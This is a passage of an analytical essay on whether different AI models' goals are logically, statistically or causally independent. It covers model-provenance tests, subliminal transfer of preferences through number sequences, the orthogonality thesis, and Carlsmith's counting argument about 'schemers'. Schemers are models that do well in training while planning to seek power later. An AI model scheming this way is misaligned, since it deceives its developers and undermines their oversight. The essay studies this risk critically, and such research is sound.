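*Two Solutions to Galton's Problem* distinguishes three kinds of association between cultural traits: purely historical, where the traits spread together; purely functional, where they go together without such spread; and a mixture of the two. Associations between the traits of AI models could easily be mixed, because two companies might respond separately to similar customers while also training on some of the same text.

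### Galton's problem

The problem this paper tries to solve dates from 1889, when the *Journal of the Anthropological Institute* printed a paper by Edward Tylor on the development of institutions, with comments. Tylor compared laws of marriage and descent across many societies to see which customs went together. Galton objected in *Discussion on 'On a method of investigating the development of institutions'* that the societies might not be separate cases. *Parasites and politics* explains that customs from a common source are copies of one original, so they can't each count as a separate result of some general cause.

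Suppose ten societies have both a certain marriage rule and a certain inheritance rule. If the societies developed separately, this is quite good evidence that one rule encourages the other. If all ten descend from one society that happened to have both, the ten cases may be little better evidence than one.

Proximity causes a similar difficulty. *Neighbours and relatives* mentions a significant correlation between countries' numbers of Nobel prizes and IKEA stores. Both are concentrated in northern Europe, where countries are neighbours and share much of their history. *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations* notes that researchers still commonly treat each nation as a separate data point.

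A simple formula shows how much difference duplication can make. Suppose *n* measurements are equally variable and every pair has a correlation of *r* because of common descent. Their average is then only as precise as the average of this many independent measurements:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Twenty related machines with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.9 independent machines, and a million would count as slightly less than two.

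Galton's problem therefore affects any survey of what AI models value. If many of the models are modified versions of one original, their agreement is weak evidence that AI training in general leads to the goals they share. It is still good evidence about what users of those models will encounter, because that does not depend on the models' ancestry.

### Testing models for common descent

Comparing two models' weights can sometimes show whether the models share an origin. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, developed a test of whether two models started from independent initial weights. It relies on the fact that a network's hidden units, the components between its input and output, can be renumbered along with their connections without changing what the network does. Random initial weights make every numbering equally likely, and ordinary training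 methods treat all the units alike, so training was just as likely to produce a renumbered copy of a model as the model itself.

The basic version of the test has three steps:

1. Measure the similarity between the two models' weights, comparing units that have the same number.
2. Renumber the first model's units at random and measure the similarity again. Repeat this, say, 999 times.
3. Find where the original similarity ranks among all 1,000 results.

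If the initial weights were independent, the original numbering has no special relationship to the second model, so its result is equally likely to have any rank. It would rank first one time in 1,000, so ranking first gives a p-value of 0.001. But if someone made one model by fine-tuning the other (training it further on new data), most units will still resemble their counterparts, and the original numbering will fit far better than the random ones.

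A faster version pairs each unit with the most similar unit in the other model, then checks whether paired units tend to have the same index. This can produce much smaller p-values without an enormous number of repetitions.

Zhu and colleagues tried their tests on 21 models with the same architecture as Llama 2, a language model from Meta. The tests found all 69 dependent pairs among the 210 pairs of models. One of the models, Llemma, was trained further on 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 37.5% of the number used to train Llama 2.

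Someone could hide a model's ancestry from these tests by renumbering its units, so the researchers also designed a test that first matches up the units of the two models. This test works across different architectures and can identify which parts of a model came from another, but its results are not exact p-values.

This is strong evidence, but only about initial weights. Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if their initial weights were, even if both were trained on the same data or one was trained on the other's outputs. Two models could get their goals from the same text, the same raters and the same specification and still be independent in this sense. Finding that two models share initial weights does not show that their goals have a common origin either, since two companies might start from one model and then train opposite goals into it.

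*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the random order of a model's training examples, and its test does not require the suspected copy's weights. Language models tend to memorize later examples better than earlier ones. If Alice shuffled her training data, and Bob's model assigns higher probability to the examples that came late in her training than to those that came early, then Bob's model probably derives from hers. An independent model should show no such relationship, whatever Bob trained it on.

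The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of models from two families, Pythia and OLMo. The p-value was about one in 100 million or smaller in all but six cases. They also compared two Pythia models trained separately, one on a text collection and the other on the same collection with duplicates removed. The order of one model's training examples had almost no correlation with the probabilities the other assigned to them. The test correctly treated the two models as independent, although they shared most of their training text.

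The two definitions of independence agree about some pairs of models and disagree about others:

| How the models are related | Independent initial weights? | Independent of the first model's training order? |
|---|---|---|
| One is a fine-tuned version of the other | No | No |
| Different initial weights, same text in separately shuffled orders | Yes | Yes |
| Same initial weights, same text in separately shuffled orders | No | Yes |
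| The second started from its own initial weights and trained on the first one's outputs | Yes | No |

In the last row, the first model's training order could affect its outputs and, through them, the second model. The test might not detect such an indirect influence.

Kuditipudi and colleagues also found that two models trained separately on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its derivative. The similarity in values that Mazeika and colleagues measured between models is therefore not good evidence that those models descend from a common one.

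### Preferences passed on through numbers

Experiments on "subliminal learning" show that training on another model's outputs may pass on a goal even if the outputs have nothing to do with it. In the original experiments by Cloud and colleagues, a "teacher" model with a preference for a certain animal wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed anything that referred to the animal and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it named the teacher's favourite more often than it had before the fine-tuning.

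The effect did not appear when the researchers made teacher and student from different base models, so a shared starting point seemed necessary. Cloud and colleagues offered a theoretical explanation. If teacher and student start from the same weights, then under certain conditions, training the student to imitate the teacher on any subject changes its weights in a way that also brings it closer to the teacher on other subjects.

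*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, June 2026) argued that subliminal learning was a by-product of one fine-tuning method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, whose number depends on a setting called the rank. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

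The effect also depended on context. One student model was trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher model, with the developer's standard instructions at the start of each exchange. It mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when those instructions were present and in 12.9% when they were absent, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo found the effect under much broader conditions. It occurred in a small Pythia model when they trained all the weights, so LoRA is not necessary, though the effect may still be fragile in the larger chat models that Nief and colleagues studied. It also occurred between models with different initial weights, training data, sizes and architectures.

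To test whether a shared starting point was necessary, Tang and colleagues varied the initial weights and the order of the training data separately. They found that some published Pythia models described as having different initial weights had actually started from the same ones, so a causal diagram based on those descriptions would have been wrong. They had to train new models for the comparison.

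For each student of a teacher with an animal preference, there were control students that had trained on numbers from a model without that preference. Tang and colleagues counted the runs in which a student gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did:

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
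| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and text collection | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

The 19% is the share of runs that beat the highest control, not the share of the teacher's preference that students acquired or how often they chose the animal. Beating the highest control is a demanding standard, so students in some of the other runs may also have acquired a slight preference. The percentages also depend on which training settings the researchers tried.

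The 19% is unlikely to be due to chance. There were 5,010 such runs, and if the teacher's preference had made no difference, more than 586 would have beaten every control only about 5% of the time. But the gains were usually tiny, with a median of 0.8 percentage points even among the runs that beat every control. A shared starting point is therefore not necessary for a preference to pass between models, but it makes a very large difference with number sequences. The strongest results between different Pythia models tended to come after long training that made the students somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

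To investigate how numbers could carry a preference, Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same overall frequencies, which destroyed any pattern in their order. Students still acquired between 40% and 92% of the preference that the original sequences gave them in three Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in four OLMo models. At least in Pythia, then, much of the signal lies in how often the teacher uses each number.

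In other experiments, the student wrote ordinary text and learned to match the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next word. Preferences then passed between different models about as readily as between copies of the same one. This is less surprising, because the teacher's probabilities include those for animal names, even where no animal appears in the text. When the researchers removed animal names from the calculation, the transfer became much weaker, and it almost vanished between two Pythia models of different sizes.

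Influence, unlike correlation, can be much stronger in one direction than the other. In these experiments, the smallest Pythia model passed its preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them.

### From favourite animals to terminal goals

The researchers gave the teachers their preferences and compared the students with control students, so these experiments show causation and not just correlation. A preference implanted in one model can influence another model's answers through data that never mention it. A developer who trains one model on another's outputs therefore cannot make the two models' preferences causally independent just by removing every reference to the subject.

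However, the student may not acquire the same preference as the teacher. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students on numbers from teachers instructed either to love or to hate cats. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-loving teacher named cats in 42% of answers and students of the cat-hating teacher in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. These students seem to have picked up the subject of cats but not the teacher's attitude to them. By contrast, students of a teacher that loved the colour crimson named it as their favourite in 65% of answers, compared with 3% for students of a teacher that hated it.

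The subject of a preference can change too. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) measured how training on a teacher's outputs changed the probabilities a student gave to 30 possible answers, such as different colours. In 75.3% of the tests, some other answer gained more probability than the teacher's favourite. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could increase a student's preference for green more than for emerald. The teacher and student always came from the same base model, so the results may not hold for less closely related pairs.

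If terminal goals passed between models in this way, training a student on a paperclip agent's outputs might give it the goal of making staples, or might only make it mention stationery unusually often. The student's goal would causally depend on the teacher's, although the contents of the two goals could be logically independent.

It is not yet clear whether terminal goals pass from teacher to student in this way. A student can become more likely to answer "bear" when asked about its favourite animal without wanting there to be bears, let alone wanting this for its own sake. A more relevant experiment would start with a teacher that reliably acts to bring about some outcome, then test whether its student also pursues that outcome in unfamiliar situations, and whether it still does so when its beliefs about the consequences change.

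## Which sense of independence implies which

If two agents' goals have no shared origin, it follows that the goals are uncorrelated, or that both can succeed, only under a few assumptions and only if all the claims concern the same two things. The results below apply to any two events *A* and *B*, as long as *A* and *B* mean the same thing throughout. For example, the events might be the paperclip agent getting its million paperclips and the staple agent getting its million staples, or one machine having a certain goal and its partner having a certain goal.

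### From statistical to logical independence

Let *A* have probability *a* and *B* have probability *b*, both strictly between 0 and 1. If *A* and *B* are statistically independent, the four combinations have these probabilities:

| Combination | Probability |
|---|---|
| *A* and *B* | *ab* |
| *A* without *B* | *a* − *ab* = *a*(1 − *b*) |
| *B* without *A* | *b* − *ab* = *b*(1 − *a*) |
| Neither | 1 − *a* − *b* + *ab* = (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) |

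Each probability is the product of two positive numbers, so it is positive. An inconsistent combination would have probability 0. All four combinations are therefore consistent, and *A* and *B* are logically independent.

The proof needs the restriction on *a* and *b*. The AI that wants to write down the last digit of pi succeeds with probability 0, so its success is statistically independent of every other event but logically independent of none. The same problem can arise when an event is possible but has probability 0. In *Null Events and Stochastical Independence*, Coletti and Scozzafava (1998) consider a tossed coin that might come to rest leaning against a wall, and give this probability 0. If the coin lands heads straight away, it can't also lean against the wall and then land heads on a second toss. Yet these two events meet the usual definition of statistical independence, because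 the probability of both happening is 0 = ½ × 0. Their stricter definition also requires that, if the event with probability 0 happened anyway, the other event would still have some chance of happening and some chance of not happening. Independence in this sense always implies logical independence.

For graded goals, statistical independence makes every pair of utility levels attainable, provided that each level has a positive probability. Zero correlation does not guarantee this. The two agents with the dial had uncorrelated utilities, but some pairs of levels were impossible.

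The proof also works in reverse. If *A* and *B* exclude each other, the probability of both is 0 and the covariance is −*ab*. Dividing by the standard deviations gives

corr(*A*, *B*) = −√(*ab* / ((1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)))

For two events of probability 0.3, this is −0.3/0.7, or about −0.43. If *A* entails *B* instead, the probability of both is *a*, the covariance is *a*(1 − *b*), and

corr(*A*, *B*) = √(*a*(1 − *b*) / (*b*(1 − *a*)))

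If an event of probability 0.3 entails one of probability 0.6, their correlation is about 0.53. Two events are negatively correlated if at least one of them must happen, even if both can.

These correlations can be too small to notice. Two mutually exclusive goals that each succeed 1% of the time have a correlation of about −0.01. If they were independent, both would succeed in an average of one trial in 10,000, so 10,000 trials without a double success would be weak evidence that the goals exclude each other.

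### Logical independence with correlation

The converse fails because logical independence puts almost no limit on the probabilities. Suppose there is a 0.4 probability that the paperclip goal and the staple goal both succeed, a 0.4 probability that both fail, and a 0.1 probability for each goal that it alone succeeds. Every combination is possible, but the correlation is 0.6.

Sun (2026), in *Revisiting the logical independence*, proves only that if events are logically independent, some assignment of probabilities makes them statistically independent. For two events, one can choose any probability for each and multiply them to get the probability that both occur. These may not be the right probabilities.

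Sun also describes a case in which whether two coin tosses are independent depends on whose probabilities one uses. One observer thinks that the first coin, here called silver, lands heads with probability 1/4 and the second, copper, with probability 3/4. Another observer thinks the reverse. Both regard the tosses as independent. Someone who cannot tell which observer is right and averages their probabilities gives each coin a 1/2 probability of heads, but gives two heads a probability of 3/16 rather than the 1/4 that independence requires. For this person, heads on the silver coin is evidence that the copper coin is the one biased towards tails.

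One might still hope to treat logically independent events as statistically independent by default. Karl Popper and David Miller proved in 1987 that this cannot be a general rule. Let *A*, *B* and *C* be the success of the paperclip, staple and drawing-pin goals, and suppose that all eight combinations are possible. Then "*A* and *C*" is logically independent of *B*, and "*A* and *B*" is logically independent of "*B* and *C*". The rule therefore gives two values for the probability that all three goals succeed:

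P(*A* and *C*) × P(*B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B*) × P(*C*)

P(*A* and *B*) × P(*B* and *C*) = P(*A*) × P(*B*)² × P(*C*)

They are equal only if one of the events has probability 0 or *B* has probability 1.

Goals that overlap can be logically independent but statistically dependent. Suppose one agent wants both paperclips and staples, another wants both staples and drawing pins, and each product has an independent 1/2 chance of being made. Either agent can succeed or fail whether or not the other succeeds, but their successes have a correlation of 1/3 because both need staples.

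### The causal Markov condition

We can infer statistical independence from causal independence if we assume the causal Markov condition. Under this condition, if we know a variable's direct causes in a causal diagram without loops, the only other variables that can help us predict it are those it affects. Two variables are therefore statistically independent if neither influences the other and they have no common cause.

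A simple case shows why. Suppose that *A* depends only on some factors *U*, that *B* depends only on other factors *V*, and that *U* and *V* are statistically independent. Then

P(*A* and *B*) = P(*U* produces *A* and *V* produces *B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B*)

The proof assumes that the background factors are independent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), Judea Pearl treats the Markov condition as such a theorem, which applies once a model includes enough of the causes. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines treat it more as an empirical assumption about well-chosen variables. They point out that randomised trials rely on a special case of it. If a coin toss decides who gets a drug, nothing else should influence both treatment and recovery, so a correlation between them is evidence that the drug works.

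For goals, the condition requires causal independence with respect to every source that varies across the population. Independent initial weights, for example, are not enough if only some pairs of models share human raters.

There are several other ways to get a correlation without a causal connection of the relevant kind:

- The variables may overlap. If *X*, *Y* and *Z* are unrelated, *X* + *Y* and *Y* + *Z* will still correlate, for the same reason as the goals that both included staples.
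- A measurement of the common cause may be too coarse. Knowing only that two models trained on "a lot" of the same text may not remove the correlation that the exact amount produces.
- The sample may be selective. Suppose each of two machines wants paperclips with probability 1/2, independently, but a trade magazine lists only the factories where at least one machine does. Among the listed factories, the correlation is −0.5.

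The encyclopedia also gives the example of pairs of quantum particles whose measured spins are perfectly anti-correlated, although no local common cause explains this. Anyone comparing AI models is more likely to have trouble with trends over time, like those in Venetian sea levels and British bread prices.

### Faithfulness and influences that cancel

Inferring causal independence from statistical independence also requires the faithfulness condition, the assumption that the only statistical independencies are those that the Markov condition implies. *When causation does not imply correlation* (2015) sums this up in the slogan "no causation without correlation".

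Hesslow gave the usual counterexample in 1976, and *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (Marx, Gretton and Mooij, 2020) retells it. Birth control pills can increase the risk of thrombosis directly, but they also prevent pregnancy, which is itself a cause of thrombosis. If the two effects were exactly equal in size, taking the pill would be uncorrelated with thrombosis.

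An influence can also cancel against a common cause, a possibility that *Testing the identification of causal effects in observational data* (2022) describes. Suppose the paperclip agent and the staple agent compete for steel, and half of all weeks bring a large delivery:

| Delivery | Chance that the paperclip agent succeeds | Staple agent's chance if it does | Staple agent's chance if it does not |
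|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 80% | 60% | 90% |
| Small | 20% | 10% | 40% |

Whatever the size of the delivery, the paperclip agent's success lowers the staple agent's chance of success by 30 percentage points. But the paperclip agent succeeds mostly in weeks with large deliveries, which also help the staple agent. Over all weeks, the staple agent succeeds 50% of the time when the paperclip agent succeeds (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10%) and 50% of the time when it does not (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40%). Their successes are therefore statistically independent, even though the agents are rivals. If someone switched off the paperclip agent, the staple agent's success rate would rise to 65%.

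Exact cancellation requires a coincidence. If the staple agent lost 29 points to competition instead of 30, the correlation would be about 0.01. For linear models, Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines proved that the settings at which influences cancel have measure zero, just as a line has no area. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore describes faithfulness as a reasonable principle of method but not a necessary truth about causes.

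In practice, an approximate cancellation can be just as misleading, because an ordinary sample would not distinguish a correlation of 0.01 from zero. Marx and colleagues note that apparent violations of faithfulness are surprisingly common in finite samples. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, point out that programs that infer causal diagrams from data delete a real connection when a test fails to detect it, which can make them get the direction of other arrows wrong.

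The philosopher Nancy Cartwright and the economist Kevin Hoover object that cancellation is often deliberate. Steel (2006), in *Homogeneity, selection, and the faithfulness condition*, illustrates this with a town that improves its roads. Better roads prevent some accidents but encourage speeding, so the town hires just enough police to keep deaths from rising. Steel replies that trying to balance two influences works only if other disturbances are weak, and in economies and ecosystems they are usually strong. He allows that near-cancellation occurs in laboratory organisms with almost identical genes and surroundings.

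Training AI models seems closer to the laboratory in this respect. A developer might train one model on another's outputs, then adjust that training until the two models' measured preferences no longer correlated. The developer could repeat this under nearly identical conditions. A lack of correlation would then be poor evidence that the models' preferences were causally independent.

Statistical independence can also be a numerical coincidence. In an example from the Australian Mathematical Sciences Institute, someone rolls two dice. The second die shows a three with probability 1/6, the total is at most four with probability 1/6, and both happen with probability 1/36, the product of the two. The events are therefore independent, even though the second die affects the total.

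*Independent Events in a Simple Random Experiment and the Meaning of Independence* (2012) suggests a way to tell accidental independence from genuine independence. Slightly changing the probabilities destroys nearly all accidental independence, but biasing two separate dice does not make one die depend on the other. For example, if the second die shows a one 20% of the time, at the expense of sixes, the chance of a total of at most four rises from 16.7% to 18.3%. The chance given that the second die shows a three stays at 16.7%, so the two events are no longer independent. An investigator who finds that two agents' goals are uncorrelated could likewise vary the training conditions and see whether the goals stay uncorrelated.

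### A common cause that never varies

Varying the conditions also helps with a more ordinary failure of faithfulness. Suppose separate teams build the two machines in each factory, but every team trains its machine on the same manual. Each machine has a 90% chance of wanting paperclips with the manual and would have a 10% chance without it. Both machines in a factory then want paperclips with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so their goals are statistically independent. But the manual influenced both goals, since most of the machines would not have wanted paperclips without it.

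Suppose the manual reaches only half of the factories, and both teams use it in those factories. Each machine wants paperclips with probability 0.5, but both do with probability 0.41, so the correlation is 0.64. As with the silver and copper coins, the correlation comes from not knowing which of two situations we are in.

| Who uses the manual | Partners agree about wanting paperclips | Correlation |
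|---|---|---|
| Every factory | 82% | 0 |
| Half of the factories | 82% | 0.64 |

The rate of agreement is the same in both populations. Correlation measures whether two goals vary together across agents, so it cannot detect a cause that produces no differences between the agents in a population.

Steel does not find this kind of failure very troubling, because researchers can see from the data that a variable never changes. But they can see this only if they have recorded the variable. Someone who surveyed the machines' goals without knowing about the manual would find no correlation and might conclude that the goals had separate origins. Training records would reveal the mistake, as would building some machines without the manual.

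### When the variables change

For one pair of variables, causal independence implies statistical independence if the Markov condition holds and the sample is not selective. Statistical independence implies logical independence if no probability is 0 or 1. Inferring statistical independence from logical independence requires information about the probabilities. Inferring causal independence from statistical independence requires faithfulness and variation in any possible common causes.

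This chain of implications fails if an argument moves from which goals the agents have to whether those goals succeed. Suppose two companies with no contact each build a machine and toss a coin to choose its goal. Heads gives the machine a goal that needs 60 units of steel, and tails gives it one that needs 20. The two machines share 100 units. Their goals are causally and statistically independent, and all four combinations can occur. But in a quarter of cases both machines need 60 units, so at most one can succeed. If exactly one always succeeds in these cases, and each machine is equally likely to be the one, the correlation between their successes in these cases is −1.

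The Markov condition still holds here. The stock of steel is a common cause of the machines' successes, but it did not influence the choice of goals. The goals may also be logically independent, since both machines could succeed if there were more steel.

Separate origins affect how often such clashes arise. If one company built both machines and used a single coin toss for the pair, both would need 60 units half the time instead of a quarter of the time. But once both machines have goals that need 60 units, the shortage is the same however many coins or companies were involved.

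A chess program that plays against a copy of itself shows the opposite combination. The two players have the same weights and training, so their goals have a very close common origin. One player's goal is a win for White and the other's is a win for Black, so the goals are mutually exclusive. If each side wins 30% of games and the rest are draws, the correlation between a win for White and a win for Black is −0.43. With the usual scoring of 1 for a win and ½ for a draw, the two scores always add to 1, so their correlation is −1.

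If a program's goal is to win for whichever side it is playing, two copies playing against each other have opposing goals. Two copies of a program whose goal is for there to be as many paperclips as possible, whoever makes them, have the same goal. The copies are equally closely related in both cases, but only the first program's goal refers to the agent that has it.

### The possible combinations

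The logical and statistical columns of this table are always about whether two agents' goals succeed. The fourth column applies when the causal column is about the same two successes, and the fifth when it is about the origin of the goals. We assume throughout that each goal succeeds with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, that the Markov condition holds, and that there is no selection.

| Logically independent? | Statistically independent? | Causally independent? | Example if "causally" refers to the successes | Example if "causally" refers to the goals' origin |
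|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Two factories with unconnected supplies of steel | Unconnected makers, separate steel |
| Yes | Yes | No | Competition for steel cancels against the effect of shared deliveries | One maker, separate steel |
| Yes | No | Yes | None, by the Markov condition | Unconnected makers, scarce shared steel |
| Yes | No | No | Strikes at one steelworks stop both agents | One maker, scarce shared steel |
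| No | Yes | Yes | None, because statistical independence makes all four combinations possible | None, for the same reason |
| No | Yes | No | None, for the same reason | None, for the same reason |
| No | No | Yes | None, by the Markov condition | Chess programs from unconnected makers play each other |
| No | No | No | A win for White and a win for Black depend on the same moves | A chess program plays its own copy |

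## How arguments from the orthogonality thesis change the sense of independence

People who expect advanced AI to have goals very unlike ours often cite the orthogonality thesis. But the thesis only concerns which agents are possible, not how probable they are. It also relates an agent's intelligence to that same agent's goals, so it can't by itself show that two agents' goals are logically, statistically or causally independent.

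### What the thesis claims

Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph on which each point is a logically possible agent. He holds that, in principle, agents at "more or less any level of intelligence" could have more or less any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, and it doesn't require sensible ends. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. This may be irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner.

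The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. Complex goals need memory, which a very simple system may not have, and an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis doesn't imply that giving a superintelligent agent a particular goal would be easy in practice. We can still predict something about an AI's goals if we know who is building it and what they want it to do, and they are competent.

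Armstrong considers the original thesis false if taken literally and defends a narrower version. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as the goal of being much less efficient, and it is hard to see how an agent with that goal could have become intelligent. Other goals are too complicated for an agent to function, such as a goal whose description would fill five planets or one that the agent would need twenty years to look up each time. With these exceptions, Armstrong's thesis is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. For agents that people could actually build, Armstrong makes an even weaker claim, that high intelligence constrains an agent's possible final goals extremely little.

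One of Armstrong's arguments uses an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. Suppose someone connects the oracle to a human-level AI that wants paperclips. The AI asks which of its options would produce the most paperclips and takes it. Together they form a superintelligent agent that wants paperclips, and the same oracle would work equally well for an AI that wants staples. Anyone who denies the thesis must therefore hold that nobody could build such an oracle.

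Later formulations state explicitly that the thesis is about which agents are logically possible. It requires at least one possible design for each combination of goal and intelligence, but a given design need not work with every goal. For example, an architecture that can only care about its own reward signal could not want paperclips to exist, but some other architecture could. The thesis does not cover which agents AI researchers would want to build.

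The thesis therefore resembles a claim of logical independence, but between an agent's goal and its intelligence rather than between two agents' goals. If the thesis is true, every combination of a goal and a level of intelligence is possible, apart from the exceptions.

### Why the name misleads

In geometry, "orthogonal" means "at right angles". The axes of a graph of people's heights and weights are at right angles whatever the people are like. Nearly any point on the graph describes a conceivable person, but tall people still tend to be heavier.

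In statistics, "orthogonal" often means "uncorrelated", and this usage is geometrical too. We can treat each variable as an arrow whose coordinates are the differences between each person's value and the average. The correlation between two variables is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, so it is zero exactly when the arrows are at right angles. Bostrom's image, however, refers to the axes of the graph, not to these arrows.

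*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* (2022) argues that this ambiguity has misled many people in the effective altruism movement. The essay cites two threads on a statistics website where by far the most popular comments took "orthogonal" to mean "not correlated". Armstrong's phrase "extremely little constraint" is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean that few combinations of high intelligence and a goal are impossible, or that high intelligence is about equally likely to go with any goal. The essay suggests that Armstrong meant the first, but that the second is the more natural reading.

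### From possible agents to probable goals

If we read the thesis statistically, a longer argument seems to follow from it:

1. Any goal can go with high intelligence.
2. So the goals of intelligent agents are unrelated to one another and to ours.
3. So a new AI's goals will almost surely differ from ours.

The argument moves from what is possible in step 1 to what is probable in step 2. It also moves from how intelligence relates to goals within one agent to how one agent's goals relate to another's.

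Moving from possibility to probability requires the premise that, for the agents people will actually build, knowing how intelligent an agent is tells us almost nothing about its goals. This premise doesn't follow from the claim that every combination of intelligence and goal is possible. Every combination could be possible even if 999 out of every 1,000 highly intelligent machines had the goal of making paperclips and most simple machines did not.

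Even if an agent's intelligence is independent of its goals, it takes a further premise about how different agents' goals are related to conclude that two agents' goals are independent of each other. Suppose each of 100 factories has one clever machine and one simple one. In half of the factories both machines have the goal of making paperclips, and in the other half both have the goal of making staples. Intelligence is then statistically independent of goals, because half of each kind of machine has each goal, but each machine's goal perfectly predicts its partner's. Given the causal Markov condition, it would be enough to add the premise that no source of goals varies in a way that affects both agents.

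Statistical independence is not enough for step 3. When every factory used the same manual, the machines' goals were statistically independent, but most of the machines wanted paperclips. To conclude that a new AI's goals will differ from ours, we also need to know that goals like ours are improbable for an AI.

### The 2022 critique

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* describes the confusion as a motte and bailey, in which someone argues for a strong claim (the bailey) but, when challenged, defends only a weaker one (the motte). Here the motte is the claim that unfriendly AI is possible. An inner bailey is the claim that there is a substantial chance of it, and an outer bailey is the claim that intelligence and goals are almost entirely independent, so unfriendly AI is nearly certain.

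The essay cites three writers who seem to go beyond the motte. Denkenberger and colleagues described an AI's goals as "essentially arbitrary" and cited Bostrom. The philosopher William MacAskill, summarising the scenario associated with Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, wrote that the AI's aims would almost certainly differ from humanity's. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, asked why we should expect, without a specific reason, to hit a tiny target in an enormous space. His question at least shows that the argument depends on how AIs get their goals.

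Two polls accompany the essay. In one, 14 of 16 people answered that the thesis implies no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and terminal goals, but some of them may have taken "no relationship" to mean that neither strictly entails the other. In the other, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 people chose options about theoretical possibility, but they may have been influenced by an early comment that called the statistical claim "clearly false". The polls are too small and too flawed to show which reading is more common. The essay gives a suitably wide estimate, that between 20% and 80% of effective altruists familiar with the thesis read it statistically.

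*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* also concludes that the thesis, properly understood, has almost no practical relevance. That seems too strong, because someone who is 99% sure that any superintelligent AI would discover what is right and act on it should become less sure after accepting Armstrong's arguments. Armstrong thinks the thesis is useful to AI designers mainly as a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

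The essay lists several ways in which intelligence and goals might be related. For example, an AI might be unable to model social behaviour well without acquiring some sense of social responsibility. Another suggestion is that human-friendly AI may be about as easy to build as any other kind, so that most AIs are friendly because most developers want them to be. But this would not require intelligence and goals to be related, since developers might make their simple and clever machines equally friendly. The developers' wishes would be a common cause of many machines' goals, so this possibility threatens the second premise of step 2 rather than the first.

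*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes a more careful argument that separates the thesis from claims about training. The thesis is used only to show that making an AI very capable does not guarantee that it has any particular final goal. The second premise is that it is hard to give an AI the values one wants, or at least to be confident of having done so before deploying it. The conclusion is that we should not be extremely confident that training has removed an AI's undesirable tendencies. This is much weaker than step 3, and Tarsney is unsure whether the second premise is true.

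### Counting possible goals

Counting arguments are meant to supply the missing probability by comparing the number of goals of each kind. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines one about "schemers", AIs that perform well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. Suppose that developers reward a model for collecting gold coins in each training episode. A non-schemer must want something closely tied to the coins or the reward. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, since any of these goals might give it a reason to collect coins now and seek power later. So "more" schemers than non-schemers would do well in training, and other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

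This argument allows for some effect of training, since it counts only models that earn a high reward. But Carlsmith does not accept it as it stands. There seem to be infinitely many possible goals, so comparing them requires a measure (a rule for how much weight each set of goals gets) instead of a count. It is also unclear why training should be equally likely to produce each model. Most arrangements of car parts are not cars, but this doesn't make cars hard to build, because builders don't arrange the parts at random.

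Carlsmith supposes that there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each step of training can at least halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to overcome this ratio, and training a very large model may take more than a million. A huge ratio therefore need not be decisive, but the example does not show that training would remove schemers.

Carlsmith finds a "hazy" version of the argument persuasive. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up a schemer, so without a strong reason to think that training avoids them, the possibility deserves substantial weight. Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than humans, understands its situation and has gone through standard training.

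Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, respond with a parallel argument whose conclusion is false. Many more functions fit a network's training examples but fail on new ones than succeed on both. By the same reasoning, we should expect networks to learn functions of the first kind, which is called overfitting.

One of their examples is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair is 19,999 to the power of 100 million, which has about 430 million digits. Requiring the right answers to the 992 training problems shortens this number by only about 4,300 digits. Almost none of the remaining functions gets even half of the other sums right, yet real networks learn to add.

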